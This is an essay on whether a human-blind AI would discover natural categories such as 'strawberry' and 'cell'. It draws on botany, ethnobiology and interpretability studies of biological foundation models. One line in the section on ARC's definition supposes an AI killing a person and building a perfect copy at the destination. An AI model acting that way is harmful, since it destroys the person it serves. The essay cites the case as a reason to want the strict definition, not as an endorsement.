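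The flesh can come from almost any tissue near the seed. *Detailed Seed Cone Morpho-Anatomy Provides New Insights into Seed Cone Origin* describes how podocarps, a family of conifers, produce it from the base beneath the seed, from a scale that covers the seed, or from that scale fused with the seed coat. These plants have their surroundings in common. *Heterochrony and repurposing in the evolution of gymnosperm seed dispersal units* explains that high, windy places with few animals favour seeds with wings, while lower places with dense vegetation and many animals favour flesh.

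This looks like a property cluster of Boyd's type, with a known mechanism. Softness, sugar and a change of colour occur together because animals repeatedly spread the seeds of plants that combined them. From the colour of an unfamiliar berry we can make a fair guess about its sugar and whether its seeds are ready to be dispersed. An AI modelling a forest with no people in it would make better predictions if it had a variable for this cluster. The category does depend on observers in one way, because the eyes and appetites of birds and mammals shaped it, but an AI can model a thrush without learning how people use fruit.

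| Object | Ripened ovary? | Flesh that gets seeds carried? | Dessert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flesh of a strawberry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Achene of a strawberry | Yes | No, it travels with the flesh | Only with the flesh |
| Red cup around a yew seed | No | Yes | No |
| Grain of wheat | Yes | No | No |

A human-blind AI would have good reasons to form the first two categories. One follows ancestry, since flowering plants inherited their ovaries from a common ancestor, and the other follows function. The two categories classify the strawberry's flesh differently, and even together they would not be enough to identify which plants people eat as dessert.

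### A hybrid that growers copy

The strawberry task doesn't mention fruit, so the AI could ignore all this if "strawberry" had a clear boundary of its own. The strawberry sold in shops is *Fragaria × ananassa*. *Insight on Rosaceae Family with Genome Sequencing and Functional Genomics Perspective* reports that it arose by accident in France in the mid-1700s, from a cross between a Chilean species and a North American one. *Generation and analysis of ESTs from strawberry (Fragaria xananassa) fruits* adds that the Chilean parent was known for its size and the American one for its flavour. Neither parent is native to France, so people had to bring both across the Atlantic first.

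Like both its parents, the hybrid has eight sets of chromosomes. It has 56 chromosomes in total, compared with 14 in the most common wild species, the woodland strawberry *Fragaria vesca*. According to *Genome-wide gene network uncover temporal and spatial changes of genes*, earlier studies traced its genome to four wild ancestors with two sets each. A diagram of its descent would therefore show several branches joining rather than a single branch.

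Growers propagate strawberries from runners, so every plant of a variety is a copy of one original seedling. Kämper and colleagues studied part of a Queensland farm that had 44 rows of a variety called Red Rhapsody next to 49 rows of one called Sundrench, which genetically amounted to two individuals.

This is true of the flesh but not of the seeds. Kämper and colleagues tested ten seeds from each strawberry and found that about 98% had been fertilized by pollen from the same variety. But even a self-pollinated seed receives a reshuffled selection of its parent's genes. Two strawberries from one clone therefore contain several hundred embryos that differ from one another.

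### The genome as a natural latent

Wentworth makes an argument about trees that also applies to strawberries. Long before anyone could read DNA, people could work out that something had to carry the information that made the members of a species so alike and able to interbreed, just as someone without a thermometer can know that a gas has a temperature. That something turned out to be the genome. Once we know the species' typical sequence and some general background about the world, examining one tree teaches us very little about most others. We can also estimate the sequence from any moderately large sample of the trees. The typical sequence is therefore a natural latent over the species.

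He also points out that when people first saw under a microscope that wood consists of cells, they learned something new about trees, a category they already had. They didn't decide that the things they had called trees were really "cell-trees" and that there had never been any trees. Similarly, strawberry eaters accepted or ignored the botanical news that the pips are the fruits, and went on using the word "strawberry" for the same objects.

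The genome easily meets the redundancy condition, since any ordinary flesh cell from either of two strawberries of the same variety contains nearly the whole sequence. One assembled version of the garden strawberry's genome has about 698 million letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes up to two bits, and the whole sequence takes roughly 1.4 billion bits. That is 19 times the size of the list of cell types and positions worked out earlier for an 11.5-gram fruit, though a compressed version of the genome would be shorter because nearly half of it consists of repeats. An AI that modelled many strawberries in detail would waste a great deal of memory if it stored the sequence separately for each one.

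Mediation is harder to satisfy. Two strawberries on the same plant share weather and soil as well as genes, so the size of one helps predict the size of the other even when we know the genome. We can reduce the problem by comparing fruits from different farms and years, or by including growing conditions in the background information.

The result depends on people because they made the clones. Wentworth remarks that if only one tree survived the destruction of the Earth, much of its DNA would no longer predict anything elsewhere and would stop being a natural abstraction. The reverse happened to the garden strawberry. When the first seedling sprouted in France, much of its particular combination of genes appeared nowhere else. That combination came to summarize plants all over the world because gardeners liked the fruit and kept multiplying and crossing the descendants. People caused the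 pattern, but an AI could discover it by sequencing the plants in a few fields, without knowing who planted them or why.

### One variety, one species or the whole genus?

The AI would find several such patterns, one inside another. If all its samples came from Red Rhapsody plants, it would form a category for that variety. If it sampled many varieties, it would find what garden strawberries have in common. But this broader category wouldn't account for everything two Red Rhapsody plants share, because they would still have genes in common that the rest lack.

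A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work described the same difficulty with trees. Someone who has seen only firs will have a concept of "tree" that includes everything firs share. No single variable works for firs and acacias together, because two firs are alike in ways that a fir and an acacia aren't. The reader suggests layered categories, with one natural latent for firs, another for acacias, and a third for what different types of tree have in common. For strawberries, the layers would be the variety, the hybrid species, the genus *Fragaria* and the rose family. English speakers use "strawberry" roughly for the genus, but nothing in the genomes makes that layer more special than those above and below it.

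The genus *Fragaria* does have a good claim to being a category. It contains 21 known species, and *The genome sequence and transcriptome of Potentilla micrantha* notes that all of them bear berries. Its lineage separated from that of the cinquefoils, a genus of about 500 species, around 24 million years ago. So the AI would find a real gap between *Fragaria* and its relatives, and a visible trait that all its species share.

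But some members look unlike a shop strawberry. The wild line with 193 achenes has soft, pale yellow berries that smell of banana and pineapple. Its largest berries weigh 1.67 grams on average, compared with 20 to 26 grams for the Queensland fruit. An AI that recognised strawberries by redness and size would exclude it, while one that used ancestry would include it. If the operators hadn't specified a species, the AI might choose it, since a smaller fruit should have fewer cells to match.

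The opposite mistake is also possible. The mock strawberry, *Potentilla indica*, has a round, red, swollen receptacle covered with achenes, and people often take it for a wild strawberry until they taste it and find it has almost no flavour. By descent it is a cinquefoil, but a classification by visible structure would put it with the strawberries.

### Leaves and green fruit

A more basic limitation of the shared genome is that a strawberry plant's leaves, roots and runners contain it too. By Wentworth's argument, a human-blind AI would have the category "strawberry plant", but the order is for the part that people eat. An AI that put two matching leaves on the plate would still meet the genetic criterion.

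The AI needs a second variable to pick out the right part, and the plant's physiology provides one. The flesh and the achenes are different organs, but they develop as a unit. *A roadmap for research in octoploid strawberry* explains that a strawberry sets fruit only if enough of its achenes are fertilised, because these produce the growth hormone auxin. In Kämper and colleagues' data, the number of fertilised achenes accounts for 42% of the variation in weight among Red Rhapsody strawberries and 68% among Sundrench ones. A model that ignored the achenes would therefore predict the flesh badly. This is a better physical reason to treat the strawberry as one object than the botanist's or the cook's definition.

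Age is more awkward, because the parts of a strawberry mature at different times. *Cytokinin Oxidase/Dehydrogenase 1 (FvCKX1) Coordinates Receptacle Growth and Achene Maturation in Strawberry* (2026) divides the development of the fruit into 12 stages. The achenes (pips) grow fastest during the first four and are mature by the sixth. The flesh grows fastest in the seventh and eighth, when ripening begins, and is still expanding slowly at the end, so there isn't one moment at which the whole strawberry is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a general tension between fixed kinds and members that change, which is mild for atoms and galaxies because they last so long, whereas the Queensland strawberries went from flower to harvest in about four weeks.

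People would call a hard green strawberry a strawberry, but if they ordered two strawberries, they would be disappointed to get hard green ones. An AI could recognise ripeness without help, because softness, sugar and colour change together, but it couldn't tell from the order that ripeness matters.

### The usual cause of strawberry observations

The Alignment Research Center proposes a definition that doesn't require a list of properties. People observe the shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour together far more often than they would by chance, and a strawberry is whatever normally explains this correlation, just as a glider normally explains why two sensors fire 100 steps apart. An object counts as a strawberry only if it produces the observations and every argument that explains 99.9999% of the past correlation also covers the new case.

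The center imagines an AI with a detailed physical model and a probability distribution over how the world starts out. In this model, the correlation has two main explanations. Supermarkets already contain objects with all the strawberry properties, and objects tend to keep their properties unless disturbed. The world also contains strawberry seeds with similar genomes, which grow into plants whose berries have those properties. The center then considers some unusual cases.

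| Object | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory imitation with the right look and flavour | Not a strawberry | Something other than a strawberry's physical properties produces the observations |
| Atom-for-atom replica | Not a strawberry | It has the properties, but a copying machine explains why they occur together |
| Berry from a plant regrown from a synthesised genome | Not a strawberry | The genes work normally, but the synthesis explains why they occur together |
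| Strawberry that a robot picked in a field | Strawberry | The properties have their usual origin and have lasted in the usual way |
| Robot-picked strawberry, smashed and carefully rebuilt | Not a strawberry | The rebuilding explains why it still has the properties |

Two of these are less firm than they look. If no robot had ever picked a strawberry, the usual explanation of how strawberries reach a camera would involve people picking and delivering them, so the robot's strawberry might fail. The same problem came up with glider guns, and it needs the same unproven solution. Ideally, the center would make the verdict on the rebuilt strawberry depend on whether the smashed one still counted, and whoever writes the definition decides that.

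The proposal's author at first thought that excluding the replica was a bug, but came to regard it as exactly right. If you ask an AI to take you somewhere, it shouldn't kill you and set up a perfect copy at the destination. The analogy is less convincing for food, because people care strongly about surviving the journey, but hardly anyone would mind eating a replica strawberry that was otherwise identical.

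### A duplicated strawberry wouldn't count

In the strawberry task, the obvious way to get two identical strawberries is to copy one. Oddly, by the center's definition, the plate would then hold one strawberry and one object that only resembles a strawberry. If the AI built both from raw materials, the plate would hold no strawberries. Fruit from plants regrown from a synthesised genome wouldn't count either.

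That leaves the slow method of guiding two ordinary plants so closely that their fruits match. It is unclear whether even these fruits would count as strawberries. The plan described earlier starts from real ovules, which is promising, but it then strips down the genome and grows the fruit without a parent plant, and neither step is part of the normal explanation of strawberries. The center says that its approach could define "identical down to the cellular level", but that this would be more complicated and less interesting than making sure that a real strawberry is on the plate.

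As with the acorns in the Game of Life, the threshold makes the verdict depend on how common a process is. If one strawberry in a thousand came from a plant with a synthesised genome, any adequate explanation would have to include those berries, and they would all count. Two berries with the same atoms in the same places could therefore get different verdicts, depending on which other berries were on sale when somebody collected the data.

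The first garden strawberry might have failed this test. Somebody in the early 1700s who knew only wild strawberries could have explained all their observations by wild species breeding among themselves. That explanation doesn't cover a seedling whose parents came from different continents. The center could reply that ordinary heredity explains the seedling and the rest of the story is irrelevant, but that reply depends on the center's unproven method of ignoring unused conditions. The definition works for flagging anything unprecedented, but it seems too strict as an account of what people mean by "strawberry", since they had no trouble extending the word to the hybrid.

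### Ancestry as evidence and as definition

Like the center, biologists use history to define categories. Ereshefsky and Reydon point out that biologists treat species and genera first as branches of the tree of life and only second as groups of similar organisms. When a mountain range or a stretch of sea cuts off part of a population, the isolated group may become a separate species while its members remain almost indistinguishable from those on the other side. Biologists would then count two species by descent but only one by similarity.

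A plant on another planet that happened to match *Fragaria × ananassa* gene for gene would be a strawberry by a structural standard but not by a strictly historical one. This disagreement rarely matters on Earth, because evolution doesn't produce the same billion-bit genome twice, so structure is excellent evidence of ancestry.

We can quantify this with the measure introduced at the start, the uncertainty that remains once we have an object's full physical description. Suppose that one strawberry in a million were a perfect replica. We couldn't tell from the description whether a particular strawberry was a replica, but the remaining uncertainty would be only about 0.00002 bits. Now suppose the AI copies a strawberry and puts both on the plate in random order. When someone picks up one of the two, the uncertainty about whether it is the replica is a full bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no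 question. The task itself creates this uncertainty by producing two strawberries with the same structure but different histories.

A physical model can predict what the two objects will do without representing the difference between them. They would taste the same, rot at the same rate and, if their seeds were planted, produce the same sorts of seedlings. An AI would need to represent their histories only to answer questions about the past, such as where the atoms came from.

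The structural reading also fits the request better. Yudkowsky asked for an AI to *make* two strawberries and expected it to invent biotechnology to do so, so a definition that disqualifies anything made in a new way would rule out the result he asked for. The structural reading would also be easier for a human-blind AI, since it could check the result by examining what is on the plate.

The difficulty is deciding which structures count. Ereshefsky and Reydon describe how some taxonomists tried in the 1960s and 1970s to classify organisms by overall similarity, with no theoretical assumptions. But any two organisms are similar in indefinitely many ways, and the taxonomists couldn't choose which traits to measure without some theory. Wentworth and Lorell argue that for dogs the choice hardly matters, because the genome, the fur, the face and the bark all give nearly the same group. The same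 should hold for the strawberries that exist now, since sorting by genes, cells, scent or pattern of pips would identify the same plants.

An AI designing strawberries could separate properties that have always occurred together. For example, it could keep the tissues and remove the scent, or keep the look and flavour and replace most of the genes. Each version would be a strawberry by some of the old signs but not others, and studying today's plants wouldn't settle which signs matter most. A plant with the stripped-down genome would still be a modified strawberry by ancestry, however much the AI removed, but whether it was one by structure would depend on the list of traits used.

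### Do people everywhere name the same plants?

If the living world really comes in groups, people who have never met should name many of the same ones. Anthropologists have tested this with plants and animals. In 1966 Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven compared 200 plant names in Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, with botanical species. Only about a third matched one-to-one, which suggested that the two systems had little to do with each other.

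They later changed their minds. By 1974 they had collected 471 Tzeltal names at a basic level, comparable to "oak" or "maize" in English. About 61% matched exactly one botanical species, 21% covered several species of the same genus, 14% covered species from more than one genus, and 3% divided a species into smaller groups. The match improved largely because they had stopped counting finer subdivisions, such as named kinds of bean, so even this result depends on which level of names researchers compare.

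The results for animals are similar. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that people in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished there. Scott Atran and his colleagues asked Itza' Maya in Guatemala and students in Michigan to sort their local mammals, and both groups' sortings correlated with the scientific classification at roughly 0.75 to 0.8.

These studies are good evidence against the idea that cultures divide up nature arbitrarily. They also suggest that agreement is strongest for basic groups and much weaker for broad ones. Many languages have a category for "tree", for instance, yet trees belong to dozens of families that also include herbs or shrubs. "Strawberry" would belong with the 21%, because it is an everyday name for several species of one genus, while "fruit" in the kitchen sense is closer to "tree".

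These comparisons provide less evidence about a human-blind AI. Tzeltal farmers, Michigan students and professional botanists have the same kind of eyes and brain and are about the same size. Scientific classification also grew out of European folk names, so the two were never fully independent. The local setting makes agreement easier too, because a single valley usually contains only a few close relatives of any plant, which makes the gaps between species look wider than they would in a worldwide collection.

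Usefulness also influences the names. Berlin and his colleagues noticed in their first study that Tzeltal speakers made the finest distinctions among plants they grew, and the anthropologist Eugene Hunn has argued that people leave many plants without practical importance unnamed. Strawberries are the sort of plant that gets attention because people want it. To separate the plants' influence on classification from that of human bodies and appetites, researchers would need to study a classifier without a human body or human appetites.

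## Looking for cells and fruits inside trained models

A neural network has no human body or appetites, so it could be the non-human classifier that the studies of folk names lack. Biologists and chemists have trained many networks on DNA, gene activity, microscope images and arrangements of atoms, without giving them names for the categories in the data. Other researchers have looked inside these networks and found good evidence of several biological groupings, including types of cell. But none of these studies looked for a fruit, and they don't show that a network would discover the cell itself, because people had prepared the data in ways that already separated cells or made them easy to see.

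### What would count as evidence

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the layers until the final predictions are good, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. Researchers often test whether the numbers contain a category such as "muscle cell" by fitting a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total reliably separates muscle cells from other cells, the category can be read from the numbers.

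Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search without a category in mind. It rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary learned from the network's activity. Researchers call these patterns features and work out what each one stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Readability alone is weak evidence. Suppose a model receives the coordinates of the molecule that bounces around in two rooms. If a straight wall separates the rooms, a linear probe can read the room off the coordinates before the model has computed anything. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, add that many different categories may be readable from the same numbers, and a probe can't show which of them the model relies on. So we also need to test whether the model uses the feature, for example by switching it off and checking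 whether predictions about that category suffer more than others.

We should also check whether independently trained models learn the same feature, since a single model may have learned it because of a quirk in its design. Agreement is stronger evidence if the models learned from data that different people collected in different ways. A category that did well on all of these checks would be represented in the models, which the theorems on natural latents do not guarantee.

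### Gene activity, one cell at a time

Geneformer and scGPT each learned from records of gene activity in roughly 30 million cells, by predicting parts of a record from the rest. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) searched every layer of both models for features. In Geneformer, 52% of the features matched at least one entry in databases of known biology, such as DNA repair, cell division or the activation of immune B cells. In scGPT, 31% did. The rest may be noise or real groupings that biologists haven't named.

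To test whether Geneformer uses its features, Kendiukhov chose 50 that matched the databases well and switched them off one at a time. The model's predictions typically changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the feature's biological category as for other genes. The ratio was above 2 for 60% of the features and above 10 for 12%, and the highest was 114.5. Randomly chosen features would probably have lower ratios, since these were selected for their good matches, but the results are still direct evidence that the model relies on some groupings that biologists recognise.

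The number of features is less informative. Kendiukhov reports 82,525 for Geneformer and treats each as a concept the model represents. But Kendiukhov set the dictionary size in advance at 4,608 features for each of the 18 layers, and the autoencoders used 99.5% of that capacity. A bigger dictionary would presumably have yielded more features. The total also depends on counting every layer separately, since only 2 to 3% of the features in one layer match a feature in the next. The researcher decides how finely to divide the model's knowledge, as with the resolution setting in cell clustering.

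The models were much worse at representing causes. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on or off. When an experimenter silences one, the features that respond should be those for the genes it controls. Kendiukhov tested 48 transcription factors and found this pattern for only 3, or 5 after training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues. In Boyd's terms, the models had learned clusters of properties that occur together, but little about the mechanisms behind them.

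These results support the view that a capable learner will find types of cell and the processes inside them, but not that it will find the category "cell" itself, because each record covers exactly one cell. The laboratory had already separated the cells, for instance by enclosing each in its own droplet, as Bai and colleagues did with cells from strawberry leaves. A model given only such records would not need to identify where one cell ends and the next begins.

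### Genes and family trees in Evo 2

DNA comes with fewer divisions, because nothing in a genome's string of letters marks where a gene starts. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) describes a model trained solely on 9.3 trillion of these letters from every major branch of life.

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, worked with the Arc Institute, the nonprofit that built Evo 2, to search the model for features. *Interpreting Evo 2* reports features for stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Other features respond to DNA that codes for particular shapes in a folded protein, such as a helix, although the model's training data included no proteins. Features also picked out the parts of genes in the woolly mammoth, whose genome wasn't in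 the training data. This was a fairly easy test, because mammoth genes closely resemble those of other mammals.

Goodfire tried several layers and concentrated on layer 26 of 32 because its features looked the most interesting at first sight, so the search favoured impressive results. One feature seemed to detect prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. *LAMBDA*, a later set of tests for prophage detection, reports that the feature responds cleanly to prophages in some genomes but gives a noisy or misplaced signal in others. The feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A separate classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680, so the model contains somewhat more information about prophages than this one feature captures.

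There is less evidence that Evo 2 uses its features. Goodfire saw early signs that adjusting them could steer the model towards DNA for particular protein structures, but found this considerably harder than steering a language model.

There is better evidence that another model learns similar structure. In *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, Wu (2026) trained a model, GenomeOcean, on DNA recovered from environmental samples around the world. Wu found a strong linear correspondence between GenomeOcean's internal descriptions of DNA and Evo 2's, which means that a simple formula can largely translate one into the other. The correspondence holds even though environmental samples contain whatever lives in a place, while Evo 2 learned from a highly curated collection of genomes.

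Evo 2 also places closely related species near one another in its internal space. If strawberries were in the training data, we would expect them to cluster within the rose family, in the same nested groups that a human-blind AI would find by comparing genomes. But related species have similar DNA, so this arrangement could appear even if the model didn't use it. The groups would also consist of whole plants rather than fruits.

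### Microscope images without labels

Of all these models, those trained on microscope images come closest to having to learn the category "cell". In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2024), Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues studied two models trained without text or labels to fill in hidden parts of such images. Many of the images showed cells in which researchers had disabled a gene, which often changes how the cells look.

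A linear probe identified which of 23 cell types an image showed with 97.2% accuracy, compared with about 4% for guessing. A probe also identified which of 272 experimental batches an image came from with 87.8% accuracy, compared with less than 0.4% for guessing. Slight differences in laboratory conditions are physically real and help predict the rest of an image, so the model learned them along with the biology. An operator who wanted only natural kinds would have to separate the biology from these differences.

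The 97.2% figure also doesn't show that the model picks out single cells. Donhauser and colleagues averaged the model's numbers over 36 crops of the same sample, which contained many cells of one type. The probe could therefore identify what was in the sample without information about where each cell was.

A smaller test bears more directly on individual cells. One feature responded to images of cells in which researchers had disabled genes for the proteins that hold cells together. Affected cells become small, round and isolated, but the method doesn't work on every cell, and unaffected cells stay flat and spread out. Donhauser and colleagues measured how strongly each small patch of five images matched the feature, and an expert separately outlined all 124 cells and labelled each as affected or unaffected. All 93 affected cells lay in areas where the feature was strong, and 27 of the 31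 unaffected cells lay in areas where it was weak.

So the model's internal description distinguishes neighbouring cells in the same image, although nobody had given it their outlines. But the expert drew the outlines used in the test. The feature highlighted rings around the affected cells, where a protein called actin would normally be, so it may track missing actin rather than whole cells. The evidence also covers only what can be read from the model, because Donhauser and colleagues didn't test how switching off a feature affects its predictions.

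The images had been made to show cells. Their six colour channels came from stains that highlight parts such as the nucleus, the mitochondria and the outer membrane, and a person had chosen a magnification at which cells are easy to see. Donhauser and colleagues also guided their search by using images of untreated cells to play down variation unrelated to the disabled genes, which they call a form of weak supervision.

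### Do better models become more alike?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They observed that as neural networks improve, their internal descriptions of the same things become more similar, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. They suggested that the networks are approaching a single statistical model of reality. If that is right, a capable human-blind AI should end up with much the same model as any other capable AI.

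Pictures and text both come from people, so models of matter are a better test. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, and others take a molecule written as a line of text. The main comparison measures whether the same items are close neighbours in two models' representations.

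In a simplified version of such a measure, we give two models the same 1,000 molecules. For each molecule, we list the ten others whose representations are most similar to its own, once for each model, and compare the two lists. If the models have nothing in common, the lists should overlap by only about 1% (10 in 999). The more they overlap beyond that, the more closely the models match in which molecules they represent as alike.

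Edamadaka and colleagues found that models working from text and models working from positions agreed more closely than image and language models ever had. Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately were more similar to the most accurate one. The models' descriptions were also fairly simple. They varied along about five independent directions for the smallest molecules and eight to ten for more varied collections, with fairly little difference between most models. This fits the first claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis, that the world allows compact summaries.

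But nearly all the models also agreed when given structures very unlike those in their training data. Their descriptions of these structures were similar but contained little information, and their predictions got worse. Agreement is therefore evidence that the models have learned the same things only where their predictions are good, and the strawberry task would probably involve unfamiliar structures.

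### How much of the agreement is an artefact?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger models even when the models have nothing in common. Suppose two models each describe 1,000 items with random, unrelated numbers. If they use 100 numbers per item, their similarity is about 0.09 on a popular measure called centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1. The score rises to about 0.5 with 1,000 numbers per item.

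Deeper models get a further advantage when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. If one model has 18 layers and the other has 12, the reported score is the highest of 216.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the items in one model, so that its description of one item is compared with the other model's description of a different item. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat this many times and count only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produce. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart they are.

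*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that trends in the main measure Edamadaka and colleagues used survive this correction. That makes their result for materials fairly secure, although someone would have to apply the correction to their models to be sure. Their evidence for small molecules is weaker because it relies on a measure of overall structure.

Whether two models share categories depends in good part on whether they give the same neighbours. Cell-clustering software works from lists of neighbours, so two models with the same lists would produce much the same clusters at the same setting. The choice of how many clusters to make could still differ, because it depends on how large the gaps are, and distances differ between the models.

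Other critics accept that the models are similar but reject the explanation. Huh and colleagues say the models are converging on the probabilities of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that these probabilities aren't themselves a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge on them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus about what the models are converging on.

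*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a version of the plastic-strawberry problem. If the data contain no plastic strawberries, a measure of correlation can't show whether something inside a model represents strawberries or "strawberries or convincing plastic ones", even if two models agree perfectly. The paper recommends studying how a model uses its representations in actual tasks.

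### Accurate orbits, wrong laws

Vafa and colleagues ran such a test on a network they had trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. Having learned Newton's laws of motion and gravity would explain this success, so they checked whether the network had learned something equivalent.

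They gave it some further training to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

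This test was harsh in one respect, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which the network could hardly have worked out from the orbits. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. But distance is plain from the positions, and three of the five formulas still left it out. In a broader test, the network often treated solar systems in similar physical states differently and ones in very different states alike. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it had learned a collection of rules of thumb and no general law.

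Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players place black and white pieces. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always suggested legal ones. When they trained a network further to report the whole board, it often reported a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so it had kept the information needed for the next move but lost other details.

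The Othello result isn't surprising in terms of natural latents. The networks only had to predict the next move, so they could treat two boards as the same if both allowed the same moves. Dora's one-bit note in the greenhouse left out the humidity for a similar reason. The builders of a human-blind AI therefore can't assume that if it predicts well on one task, it will have categories suited to another. An AI trained to forecast a strawberry's weight might treat two quite different arrangements of cells as the same.

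A 2022 experiment shows a milder form of the problem. Boyuan Chen and colleagues had a program analyze videos of moving objects and estimate how many variables it needed to predict their motion. For a double pendulum, which physicists describe with two angles and two speeds, the program's estimate was close to the correct four, but the researchers couldn't match all of its variables to those angles and speeds. This is consistent with the theorems on natural latents, which don't guarantee that two models store information in the same form.

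In 2023, Pablo Lemos and his colleagues, whose work Vafa and colleagues cite, recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits using a network with the laws of motion built in. A human-blind AI could have these laws built in too, since they contain no information about people. I take the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues as evidence that an accurate predictor can lack a category, but not that a capable AI with a good grounding in physics would lack it.

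### How far did people choose the result?

Stakenborg argues that today's models agree mainly because people selected their data. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and people photograph what interests them. When an image model and a language model both develop something like the concept of a car, the similarity may only reflect what is common to how people photograph and describe cars. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and decided where to point them.

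The force of this argument depends on what people had decided before training began.

| Training data | What people had already decided | What a model could still discover |
|---|---|---|
| Records of gene activity | Each record covers one cell | Types of cell, genes that work together |
| Genomes in a curated collection | Which organisms to include | Genes and their parts, family relationships |
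| Stained microscope images | Stains, magnification, which cells to grow | Differences between cells, perhaps their outlines |
| Arrangements of atoms | Which structures to include, that atoms are the units | Which structures resemble one another |

Some of the evidence supports Stakenborg. Edamadaka and colleagues arranged their models in a family tree by similarity, and the models tended to group by training data before they grouped by design. A model trained on small molecules ended up far from a model of nearly the same design trained on materials. The models' poor descriptions of unfamiliar structures also support Stakenborg, because a model that had found the general laws of matter should perform better outside its training data.

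Other results are harder to explain by selection. Edamadaka and colleagues also tested large language models, which learned mostly from human writing. Given molecules in chemists' text notation, these models agreed with the position-based ones about as well as specialised chemical models did. The notation encodes which atoms are bonded, so the input supplied part of the structure. But if each model had learned only the habits of the people who made its data, models trained so differently should agree less.

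Choosing what data to include can also leave open where the boundaries lie. The people who collected Evo 2's genomes chose the organisms, but the model still had to find the edges of genes in an unmarked string of letters. Human selection therefore seems a weak explanation for genes, but it is a strong one for cells, because people had separated or stained the cells before the models received any data.

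The concern that a model's categories come from human choices in its training data is strongest for fruits. An ordinary image model can recognise a strawberry, but it learned from photographs in which people had put strawberries, often ripe ones, in the middle of the frame. We can't infer from its success whether a system that had only modelled plants and soil would group the same objects.

### Searching raw physics for a cell

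To answer the question for cells, researchers would have to train a model on physical data that nobody had already divided into cells. The data might be the types, positions and speeds of molecules throughout a small volume, including the fluid around the cells, and the model would predict how these change. The data would include no stains, labels or separate record for each cell.

The researchers would then look for a variable that tracks whether two points lie inside the same cell. They should be able to read it more accurately from the trained model than from the raw positions or an untrained copy. Switching it off should worsen predictions about molecules near a membrane more than predictions about molecules in open fluid. Models with different designs and sensors should contain it too. As a control, the researchers could train the same models on a similar mixture of molecules without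 membranes and check that the variable doesn't appear.

None of the studies above comes close to this, partly because the data would be so hard to produce. But whole-cell simulation has advanced a good deal. In March 2026, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the full life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that scientists have stripped down to very few genes. The simulation covers about 100 minutes, in which the cell copies its DNA, makes proteins, runs its metabolism, grows and divides. It places molecules at realistic positions in three dimensions, which earlier models didn't do, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*.

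This simulation would still give a learner too much help. Thornburg and colleagues made the cell grow by adding lipids and proteins to its membrane, and they used microscope images of real cells to constrain the growth. The programmers therefore put the membrane in themselves, whereas the rules of the Game of Life don't include gliders. A model trained on the simulation's output might well find the cell, but it could be recovering a variable that was already in the program.

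Simulations closer to basic physics are smaller or leave more out. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model of the same bacterium that groups atoms into larger beads. The model contains 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules, but it is only 200 nanometres across, half the width of a typical cell and so about an eighth of the volume. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* notes that two other detailed models left out the proteins in the cell's interior. Those models also took the positions of the ribosomes, which make proteins, directly from experiments. Greenwood (2026), in *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'*, was still reporting in November on a yearly competition to advance the science needed for a virtual cell.

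None of this work comes close to a strawberry. A typical flesh cell has about 180 million times the volume of the minimal bacterium, and the 11.5-gram fruit contains nearly 2 million such cells. The bacterium is also an easy case because it lives alone inside one membrane, without the channels that connect strawberry cells.

Researchers could start smaller by training a network on the Game of Life and looking for gliders, where anyone can check the answer. Next they could simulate lipids in water, which form closed membranes without a programmer specifying them. After that, two simulated compartments joined by narrow channels would be enough to reproduce the difficulty in plant tissue. Going by measurements on real plants, a model predicting small molecules should track the pair as one volume, while a model predicting large proteins should track each compartment separately.

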